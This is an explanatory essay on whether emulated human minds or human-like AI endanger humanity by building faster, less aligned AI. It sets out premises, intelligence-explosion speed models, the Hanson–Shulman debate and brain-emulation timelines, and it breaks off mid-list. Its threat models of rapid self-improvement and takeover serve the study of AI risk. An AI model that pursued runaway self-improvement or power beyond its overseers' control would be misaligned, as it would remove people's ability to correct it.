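# Whether emulated minds and human-like AI are dangerous because they could build more dangerous AI

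## The argument and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, photograph the slices under microscopes, and use the images to build and run a software model of that particular brain. Nobody is close to doing this with a human brain. Writers on the dangers of AI are interested in it because an emulated person seems safer than an artificial mind that programmers would invent. They reason that the copy would have the original's conscience as well as their intelligence.

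Some of the same writers nevertheless count emulation as a source of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual explanation is that the danger lies in what an emulation might build. An emulated computer scientist could work on AI, perhaps far faster than a living one, and the resulting AI might not share its maker's values. If the emulation itself is as safe as the person it was copied from, it only adds one more person to a world of billions. Eth (2017) makes the same point in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, noting that seven billion beings with human-level intelligence were alive at the time and none had managed to take over. Eth therefore locates the main risk of emulation in its effect on the later arrival of AI not copied from a brain.

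*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) explores the possibility that general intelligence endangers any species that has it, because the species' power to change its surroundings exceeds its ability to foresee the results. If so, an emulation is dangerous for the same reason people are. The argument that emulations are dangerous because they could build more dangerous AI does not depend on this possibility. If that argument is sound, it applies even to a copy of an entirely decent person.

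### Four kinds of artificial mind

An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. For example, if a laboratory scanned the brain of a chemist who had just died, an emulation made from the scan could continue her unfinished paper and argue about it with her co-authors as she would have. The word comes from computer science. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. They hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, if they had a full record of its parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment.

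Researchers working toward whole brain emulation would have *partial brain emulations* along the way. These are working models of some part or function of the brain that fall short of a whole person. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial brain emulation.

*De novo AI* is AI that people design or train from scratch, without copying a brain. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a familiar example.

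*Brain-inspired AI*, which much of the literature calls neuromorphic AI, borrows working principles from the brain without copying any person. For example, neuroscientists might work out the rule by which the human cortex learns, and programmers might then run that rule on a blank network and feed it data of their own choosing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dislikes this path to machine intelligence because its makers could succeed without fully understanding what they were building (Bostrom 2014, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*).

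*Human-like AI* means an AI whose abilities and values resemble a person's, however it was made. An emulation qualifies. So would a language model that did research about as well as a good graduate student and cared about roughly the same things as that student, even though it was made without scanning anyone's brain.

De novo AI is worrying because its makers have to supply its values themselves. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI pursue what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. In their 2011 conference talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman explain why they expect this to be hard. A mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a more capable mind rearranges it more deeply. Most large-scale rearrangements would kill people, who depend on things staying roughly as they are. Possible minds probably have a far wider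 range of values than animals do, so a designer has to hit a small target within that range. The talk also lists reasons to expect the change to come quickly. Software can spread across all available hardware as fast as it can be copied, it can move to faster machines, copies of one mind cooperate more easily than strangers do, and an AI that can do AI research can work on itself.

Emulations could also copy themselves, run at high speed and cooperate easily. They would find it harder to improve themselves because the brain, as Salamon remarked, looks a lot like spaghetti code. They could still be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they differ from de novo AI mainly in that their values come from the brain that was emulated.

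### "Not a stable state"

The 2011 talk also contains an early, compact statement of the argument. Anna Salamon gave it at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work). She was presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, and both then worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable state" because "if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design AGI faster". On her account, a world with emulations therefore moves on to one of two end points, in which either somebody builds AGI or research towards it stops for good.

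The reasoning is simple enough. If a problem has a solution within reach of human-level researchers, and such researchers keep at it, then sooner or later one of them solves it. The only way to prevent that is for everyone to stop, and faster researchers make the wait shorter. (The inference does assume that AGI is within such researchers' reach. And it sets no date.)

A lasting halt to AI research might be less far-fetched in a world of emulations than in one of ordinary governments. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two states that distrust each other and want a treaty against some dangerous technology. Each could contribute copies of a mind whose loyalties it had tested exhaustively. Joint teams of these copies could inspect everything in both countries, and their employers could regularly reset them to a saved state to keep their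 views from drifting and prevent them from carrying secrets home. Such an arrangement could police a ban on AI research. It could also, as Shulman says, support a permanent totalitarianism, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Salamon said in the talk that the present world, without emulations, was unstable too. It was headed for extinction, totalitarianism, or an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machines improving machines, which people might or might not control. Instability therefore did not count against emulation in particular. Salamon asked whether passing through a world with emulations makes the good outcomes more or less likely. The tentative answer was more likely, partly because fast emulations would give a leading project extra time for safety work.

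### The five premises

Written out in full, the case for counting emulations or human-like AI as an existential risk on account of what they might build runs like this:

1. Such minds can exist before dangerous de novo AI does.
2. They can do AI research much faster than people can.
3. Some of them would choose to do it.
4. What they build could be catastrophic.
5. The resulting risk is greater than it would have been without them.

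Each of these premises can fail by itself. Premise 1 is already in doubt for emulations. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, concludes that if emulations ever come, they will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. Premise 2 depends on *subjective time*, which is time as a running emulation experiences it. An emulation running at ten times human speed experiences ten subjective years in one calendar year. Premise 3 is about motives, and premise 4 is about the *successor*, a more capable AI that an earlier emulation or AI builds or does much to help build.

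Premise 5 does not follow from the other four, because a fast new group of researchers can lower the overall risk even if it is likely to build something that could kill everyone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people left to themselves have a 90 per cent chance of building powerful de novo AI, and that such an AI has a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk is then 30 per cent. Now suppose that emulations arrive first and work a hundred times faster than people. Some of them want to build the new AI, and they are certain to succeed. But they have also had many subjective years to be careful, so the chance that their AI ends in catastrophe is only one in five. The risk is now 20 per cent, so premise 5 is false even though premises 1 to 4 are all true.

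Suppose instead that the emulations work for rival firms that skimp on safety in order to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Premise 5 is now true. The first four premises are unchanged because they are all about emulations, while premise 5 compares a world with emulations to one without them, which would still be very dangerous. Emulations make things worse in this comparison only if they bring about dangerous AI that people would never have built, make such AI more likely to go wrong, or do some separate harm.

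Bostrom and Eth both make this kind of comparison but reach different conclusions. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that if emulations come first, the world may still face a *second transition*, when de novo AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. In his view, having emulations first probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but the total risk is unclear once the second is included. Eth agrees that a second transition would probably follow and would be the more dangerous of the two, but still prefers to have emulations first, arguing that they would handle it better than people would. Both writers can accept that emulations might build something catastrophic, but they disagree about premise 5.

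### Three routes to harm

The premises are about emulations that themselves build de novo AI. Writers who call emulation dangerous sometimes mean this and sometimes mean a different danger, and an objection that answers one concern may not answer another.

People might alter emulations until they are no longer human-like. In Shulman's account, an employer makes thousands of copies of a good emulated worker and gives each a different education, or a different change to the brain software that imitates a drug, an operation or a gene. The employer tests them all, keeps the best as the template for the next round and deletes the rest. Most changes to the software would leave a mind impaired or ill, but a few might raise its output. If copying has driven wages down to the cost of computing, a firm that refuses a profitable but risky change goes out of business. As the changes accumulate, they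 may produce a population that earlier people and emulations would have considered worthless. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a related suggestion that the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made at a 2019 workshop. He suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human, since giving up part of one's humanity could bring some other advantage.

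In this scenario, competition produces dangerous minds without any de novo AI and without anyone having to want them. However, copying also offers a defence. People can save a mind whose values they have tested and restart it from that copy as often as they like, before the running mind has had time to change. Shulman advises choosing and testing the early emulations with great care.

Research on emulation could also do harm even if no emulation ever runs. Bostrom expected that it would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be an AI with mostly human values and a great help to humanity, but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems on the way to it would be "quite bad", because AI developers would use the partial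 results. Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene reached a milder conclusion at the 2019 workshop. As Wiley summarises it, emulation may depend more on knowing how neurons behave at a low level than on knowing the brain's algorithms, in which case AI research might gain little from it. This argument draws on the 2008 hypothesis that a brain could be emulated without being understood.

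If emulations arrive too late to matter, or never, they cannot build de novo AI in time, and nobody can alter them into something worse. The leak from research would still be possible, because it depends only on partial success.

### When the human-like mind is itself de novo AI

The argument so far fits emulations best. Human-like AI that isn't based on a brain scan is ordinarily a kind of de novo AI, which changes the argument in several places. Premise 1 now depends on whether developers build safely human-like AI before they build dangerous AI, rather than on progress in microscopy and neuroscience. The leak from research also takes a different form, because work towards human-like AI is already AI research and its results don't have to pass into it from another field. Altering such a mind is routine, since developers retrain their models all the time.

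The opening assumption, that the mind is as safe as a person, is much weaker for a trained system than for an emulation. An emulation would have human values because it would have the machinery that produces them in people. A trained system has learned from what people wrote and did, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* stresses that fairly accurate imitation is much easier to get than a mind that works as a human one does and carries its values into new situations in the same way. A commenter in the discussion under it described language models as "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know" and argued that knowledge is the wrong thing to copy if one wants a kind machine. On this account, human kindness depends on innate drives, which arise in a tangle of thousands of small groups of neurons, and an AI that reproduced the relevant ones could be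 kind too. If that is right, a system could sound human and still lack the drives that make people safe to have around. Even if the commenter is right about the brain, training might produce kindness by other means.

Conclusions about emulations therefore do not carry over to human-like AI without further argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly argues that the systems people build now shape the ones they build next, and that a world whose first roughly human-level AI is an emulation would probably develop quite differently from one whose first is a language model. Premise 5 is harder even to state for human-like AI, because one has to say what else the developers would have been training, whereas "without them" in the case of emulations describes a world in which people carry on developing AI much as they do now.

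## How quickly emulated researchers could build a new kind of AI

Salamon's remark that simulated humans could design AGI faster than living ones does not specify how much faster. If emulations needed fifteen years for something that would take people twenty, premise 2 would hardly matter, but if they needed a month, almost nobody outside the project would have time to react. Published guesses cover that whole range, mostly because their authors disagree about how research works and only partly because of anything peculiar to emulations.

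### What a researcher gains by being software

Raising and educating a computer scientist takes about 25 years. Once one has been emulated, making a second emulation takes about as long as copying a very large file, provided there is hardware to run it on. Employers could be selective about whom they copied. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a world run by emulations, predicts in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred people.

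An emulation could also think faster than the person it was copied from if it ran on better hardware. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, while the 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the limit at about five times. Running a mind a thousand times faster takes at least a thousand times as much computing power, so a project with a fixed number of machines has to choose between running a few emulations quickly and running many slowly.

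A project could also save an emulation during one of its best hours, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the emulation would first read up on the subject, then the project would save it again and have fresh copies each do a small piece. The gain comes once and does not compound. The method also requires emulations who, unlike most people, don't mind their employer deleting them in enormous numbers.

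Copies of one person should be easy to organise, at least at first, because they start with the same memories, jargon and aims, and nobody has to train a newcomer. It is less clear how long they would keep cooperating. When Shulman argued in 2008 that loyal copies could act as a cartel, Hanson asked whether he had ever watched twins fight. Shulman replied that the copies could be reset regularly. The exchange is in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts in which Hanson mainly debates the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

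In the same debate, Shulman combined several of these advantages in one hypothetical. An emulation spends a hundred subjective years studying everything relevant to AI in eight hours of calendar time, then splits into a million copies, each running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether such a group would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month.

### More researchers and faster researchers

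The usual way to add up such a workforce is in subjective researcher-years:

researcher-years = copies × speed × calendar years

Speed here means speed relative to a living person. Shulman's million copies, working for a month at a thousandfold speed, supply 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 1/12, or about 83 million researcher-years. (The eight hours of study are more extravagant than they look, because they need a speed of about 110,000.)

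More researchers and faster researchers are not interchangeable, though counting researcher-years treats them as if they were. A thousand copies at human speed and one copy at a thousand times human speed both supply a thousand researcher-years per calendar year, but the thousand copies have to find a way to divide the work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) explains why that can be hard. Two teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one, and some work has to happen in order. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them, test them, and then start again from the result.

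A single fast researcher doesn't duplicate her own work, and she can follow a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. But she has one person's blind spots, and her copies share them. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Progress would also depend on the ability of the researchers being copied. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the benchmark economic model of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. An emulation project would mostly avoid this problem by copying someone like Radford instead of a first-year student, but it couldn't be sure of picking the right person. Hanson notes that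 researchers' publication records differ far more than anyone could have predicted, and that a copy of a star researcher might do nothing special in another field.

### A standard model of research

Tadepalli writes the benchmark model like this:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which here means how good AI methods are, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises.
- R is research effort. For a population of emulations it is copies × speed, or researcher-years per calendar year.
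- δ is a constant that sets the units.
- λ is the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the pace. If it is less than 1, researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.
- β measures how much past discoveries deplete the supply of easy ones. The proportional growth rate of A is δ × R^λ / A^β, so progress slows as A rises unless R rises to make up for it.

If emulations raise R a thousandfold and keep it there, then with λ = 1, AI methods improve a thousand times faster at any given level of A. Hanson says that where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, it looks more like a square root, which means λ = 1/2 and a speedup of about 32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for technology in general, which gives a speedup of about 178.

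β doesn't affect these figures because emulations and people face the same increasingly hard problems. If R is constant, the time to reach any given level of A is proportional to 1/R^λ, whatever β is. So an advance that would take an unchanging human workforce twenty years would take the emulations about a week with λ = 1, six weeks with λ = 3/4, and nearly eight months with λ = 1/2.

β determines how much harder the work gets as A grows. At constant R, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets β at 2.4, so each doubling takes more than five times as long. Even so, it calculates that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could produce more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress.

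These are large extrapolations from small changes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody has observed a research field grow a thousandfold overnight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a formula that predicts a smaller speedup, for a world in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. The growth rate is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, and past discoveries don't make later ones harder. Going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles the pace. So the same thousandfold increase speeds up research by a factor of 178 on one formula and 2 on the other, and we can't tell from the historical record which of them holds at that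 scale.

Trammell's own view falls in between. At any moment, a field can use only so many researchers productively, though better tools for dividing and combining work can raise that limit. Switching from human to machine researchers might raise it a lot at once, since new instances don't need years of education and can share everything they write down. But if the number of researchers keeps growing faster than the limit rises, the extra ones will still add less and less.

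### When the experiments do not speed up

Much of AI research consists of training a model and waiting to see how it turns out, and the wait is the same for an emulation as for anyone else. Let p be the share of research time that people now spend thinking, and s the speed at which an emulation thinks. If the rest of the time is waiting that nobody can shorten, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

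The term 1 − p is the time spent waiting, which stays the same, and p/s is the time spent thinking, which shrinks as s increases. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

Consider, as an example, a project that would take people ten years, with seven spent thinking and three waiting, so that p = 0.7. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking would take about two and a half days, but the waiting would still take three years, so the project would go about 3.3 times faster overall. At 5 times human speed, the thinking would take 1.4 years and the whole project 4.4 years, a speedup of about 2.3. The faster emulation would therefore finish less than a year and a half sooner, although it thinks two hundred times faster.

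The value 0.7 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speedup at s = 5 | Speedup at s = 1,000 | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |

The speed of research depends almost entirely on p when emulations are very fast, and much less on p when they are slow. Making very fast emulations even faster wastes hardware. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly concludes that the gain from using AI in research generally depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

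The formula is probably too strict, because it assumes that thinking can never replace waiting. Human researchers run experiments partly to save their own time. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs now take at least three months, which would be at least 250 subjective years for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. Such a researcher would have a strong reason to get more from old data, extrapolate from tiny models, or look for improvements that need no experiments. That would increase the share of time that depends on thinking, though nobody knows by how much.

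AI research uses both thinking labour and computing power. In their economic analysis, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that runaway acceleration is possible only if labour can substitute well enough for computing power. There is little evidence on whether it can. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

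Buying more computers helps only up to a point. It allows more experiments at once, but, as Trammell stresses, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Faster chips or better methods can speed up this sequence, but more of the same chips may not. Emulations would also need computers to run on, so a project with a fixed stock of machines would have less computing power for experiments each time it added researchers.

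### The case for a fast route

Emulations could of course try to speed up the computers too. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes what he calls a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that human-level AIs take over the job of designing them. After two years the designers are running twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. (Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would intervene, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the limits they impose.)

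The sum is correct, but the result holds only if every part of the two-year cycle speeds up along with the designers. If half of the cycle is spent building factories and making chips, and that work goes no faster than before, each doubling takes at least a year. Ten doublings then take about twelve years, compared with just under four in Chalmers's example. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly for this reason. New hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can put an improved program to work almost at once.

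Chalmers writes that emulation "is not clearly a path" to machines more intelligent than any human, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer. He suggests that emulated people on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might invent such machines by some other method much sooner than living people would. He counts diminishing returns among the more serious obstacles to further gains in intelligence. If a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. He replies that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still achieve a lot.

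Shulman's 2008 argument doesn't depend on new chips, because the emulated researchers in his model work on emulation software. The stock of knowledge grows at a rate equal to the amount of hardware times the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run. That number depends on the stock of knowledge. If it rises in exact proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If it rises more slowly, the growth rate falls over time, and if it rises faster, the growth rate keeps increasing. More hardware speeds up growth in all three cases.

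Shulman expected runaway progress because emulations would make the research workforce much larger and more able. Until the first emulation was cheap enough to employ, a few thousand living people of mixed ability would have been making respectable progress. If a government then gave the project a large share of the country's server farms, millions of copies of the best of those people could take over the work.

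Chan and colleagues put numbers on a very similar loop, in which AI systems do all the research needed to improve themselves. Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. They cite central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and from the averages (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about seventeen months, provided that computing power, data and slow experiments didn't limit it. A λ above 1 is suspicious, since it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, which would make the returns to labour look better than they were. Tadepalli gets 1.07 for the comparable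 ratio, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could be above or below 1.

None of these estimates carries over directly to emulations. When an AI system discovers a better way to run AI systems, its owners can run more of them, but the same discovery by an emulation doesn't increase the number of emulations. The emulated workforce grows only if somebody makes emulations themselves cheaper to run. Hanson thought engineers would quickly cut that cost by several orders of magnitude and then find further savings very hard. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make even the early savings without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. If he was right, the loop among emulations stays weak until the new kind of AI is nearly within reach. But emulations can build that AI without a loop if they have enough researcher-years and experiments, and the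 AI can then start a loop of its own.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson has heard a much bolder version of the fast case, and his reply to it is the most detailed argument for slower progress. In that version, there are a million emulations of top AI researchers. Each would be a hundred times as productive as the average researcher at human speed, and each runs a million times faster than that. Only about a thousand average researchers have ever worked on the problem at once, so progress should be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work should take a tenth of a second.

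His best-known objection is that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. He argues that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that adding researchers increases the number of papers faster than it increases useful progress. Countries that spend more on research don't grow noticeably faster, but they would if the returns were anywhere near proportional.

Diminishing returns to research effort alone weaken the argument surprisingly little. If progress follows the square root of research effort, a hundred billion times the effort still gives a speedup of about 316,000, and the three centuries of research would take a little over eight hours. Cost is a stronger objection. A million emulations at a million times human speed use at least as much computing as a trillion at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on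 AI research, and the emulation era would already be under way during that growth. Hanson adds that the same money could speed up research in any field that doesn't wait on slow physical processes, so he sees no reason why AI should advance much faster than the others.

His own estimate starts from the last point. In the modern world, economies grow mainly through innovation, so each doubling of the economy corresponds roughly to one rung on a ladder of general technological progress. Research on de novo AI climbs the ladder along with everything else. The arithmetic then goes like this:

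1. At past rates, de novo AI would reach human level in two to four centuries. Call it three.
2. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings, or twenty rungs.
3. If emulations arrive halfway up, ten rungs remain.
4. If an economy of emulations doubles every month, it climbs them in ten months.

He then considers what might change the answer. Emulations could look inside working copies of brains and experiment on them, which ought to help AI research in particular. He compares studying brains this way to learning to program by reading other people's spaghetti code, and doubts that it would double the rate of progress. If it did, the work would take five doublings instead of ten. Other factors could make AI take longer. Progress depends partly on computer hardware, which he expected to improve more slowly relative to other technology than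 it had in the past. An economy of emulations can also grow by making more emulations, which brings no new ideas. If half its growth comes from this, each rung takes two doublings, and ten rungs take twenty months.

Five to twenty months fits what Hanson told his interviewer in 2016, that the era "may only last a year or two". In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected any AI-dominated economy to go through another transition of similar size within a year or two.

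The least reliable number is the three centuries. Hanson got it by asking researchers with at least twenty years in AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the last twenty. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he reports that they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration, which implies 200 to 400 years. That estimate now looks too long. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The rest of the arithmetic still works with a shorter estimate, but it predicts a far shorter era. If emulations arrived when de novo AI was fifteen years away at the ordinary pace, one rung would remain, and the whole era would last about a month.

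The ladder also assumes that experiments keep up with the faster minds. To climb ten rungs in ten months, emulations would have to do 150 years of AI research 180 times faster than people would. With p fixed at 0.7, they could speed up research by at most 3.3 times, however fast they ran, and the same work would take at least 45 years. Hanson's economy escapes this limit only if it also builds faster computers and finds quicker ways to test ideas as it grows, which is possible but does not follow from having fast minds. His estimate is therefore slower than Shulman's but much faster than the experiment formula allows with p at 0.7. Hanson is sometimes cited against premise 2, but he accepts it, at least in calendar time, and denies only that the new AI would arrive within hours or days.

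### Ten months or eight centuries

Hanson made this estimate in answer to readers who thought the emulation era too short to be worth a book. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through about 83 subjective years in a month and more than 800 in ten months. Hanson also reaches a similar figure in another way. He expects emulations to run fast enough to fit a whole career, perhaps a subjective century, into one doubling of the economy, because their training would otherwise go out of date before they retired. Ten doublings would then span ten successive careers, long enough for many changes in custom, politics and religion. At five times human speed, the same ten months would feel like a little over four years.

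"Quickly" can refer to calendar time or to the subjective time the emulations experience. On Hanson's figures, legislators might have one session of parliament to pass a law before the emulations finished. In that period, the emulations might experience several centuries, in which they could argue about the project or reconsider it.

Emulated research could even take longer than human research in subjective time. Salamon and Shulman mention that computers would seem slower to people who had been speeded up. In the ten-year project with p = 0.7, emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would finish in three calendar years, but if they stayed awake throughout, they would experience 3,000 years, nearly all of them spent waiting for results. A project could instead pause its researchers during every training run and restart them when the results came in, so that they experienced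 only the seven years of thinking. Pausing them would save a great deal of computing power, so they would get the extra time only if somebody was willing to pay for it.

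## When emulations could exist and what they would cost to run

Fast emulated researchers matter only if people can make them before dangerous de novo AI is built without them (premise 1), and can afford to run them. Both look unlikely at the moment. Neuroscientists have not yet emulated a worm, and the first human emulations would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour each to run.

### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

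*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, by the forum writer djbinder, divides brain emulation into two tasks. The first is scanning, which means recording which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through which synapses (the junctions between neurons), and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the record would fill about 2 petabytes (two million gigabytes). The microscope images used to make it would take up about 500,000 times as much space.

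The second task is learning the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time, which djbinder calls functionalization. Without these rules, a scan is like a circuit diagram with no information about what the components do. Over milliseconds, a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't, and neuroscientists have had good equations for this for decades. Over minutes and hours, synapses become stronger or weaker. Over days and weeks, new synapses form and old ones disappear. These slower changes are much harder to model because they depend on gene activity, protein production, hormones and sleep. They are also hard to observe because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same brain a day later to see what changed. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those may not behave as they would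 in a living brain.

Most existing brain models therefore leave the slow changes out and keep the connections fixed. djbinder thinks that such a model of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. An emulated computer scientist with fixed connections might be able to answer a question about a paper she had read before the scan. She could not remember the result of this morning's experiment, so she could not plan the next one. (Language models also run with fixed connections, but they can consult a long written record of their work at every step. A brain has to reread its notes from the beginning, and this one would forget the first page before it reached the last.)

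Getting the slow rules slightly wrong might be worse than leaving them out. Sleep loss, antidepressants and even single genetic differences measurably change how people think or feel. An emulation with small errors in its rules could start out like the original and gradually become different, as a person might after years on a drug. djbinder suggests the result could be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

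### From worms to people

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, the best models of it crawl in a realistic zigzag but cannot learn. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the difficulties. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, partly because the animal twists too much for software to follow. When one group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram predicted. Neurons also influence each other with chemicals they release outside their synapses.

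A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses the wiring of the entire brain. When its makers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, court or learn. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that this fly cannot form memories either, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. In September, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a group co-led by the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology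 announced a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. The map improves the scan but doesn't supply the rules for changing synapses.

Work on young zebrafish may help more with the rules. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. With both records, they can test whether a neuron's structure predicts what it does. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and expected the wiring map to be ready in 2026. Such predictions would be essential for larger brains, because nobody knows how to record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person.

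Schons also gives dates and budgets for what he considers an optimistic programme:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | First convincing emulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | under 1 million | fly complete, fish in progress | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 2030s | about $1 billion |
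| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

The human sample is less complete than it looks in the table, because people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. Checking used to be the most expensive part of the work, since a person can spend 40 hours correcting the software's tracing of a single mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated a cost of $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain. A newer tracing program from Google reduces the human work about eightyfold, and Schons now thinks a first mouse map would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. He gets about $100 billion for a first human map by simply scaling up from the mouse. He must therefore be assuming that prices will keep falling when he estimates tens of billions for an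 entire human emulation.

Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher than he estimates, a mouse emulation could come ten years later, and a human emulation 20 to 50 years later, which would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century. All these dates also depend on success with a small animal first. AI will speed up parts of the work, but Schons doubts that it will speed up all of it, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry allows.

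Another problem for premise 1 is that Schons expects the first human brain models to combine data from many people, so they would lack any particular person's memories or personality. A project that wanted to copy a leading AI researcher would have to wait longer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation as 2064 and notes that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come by another route.

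djbinder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, so on these dates emulations lose the race. Hanson is the best-known dissenter, but his view rests on the outdated forecast that de novo AI would take two to four centuries. A different way to rescue premise 1 would be to argue that the first AGI won't be dangerous, and that emulations could arrive before something worse does. Then it matters how soon they could follow AGI.

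### At least a year behind

djbinder estimates the shortest route to a human emulation if AGI arrived tomorrow and its owners used it for this purpose. The stages are:

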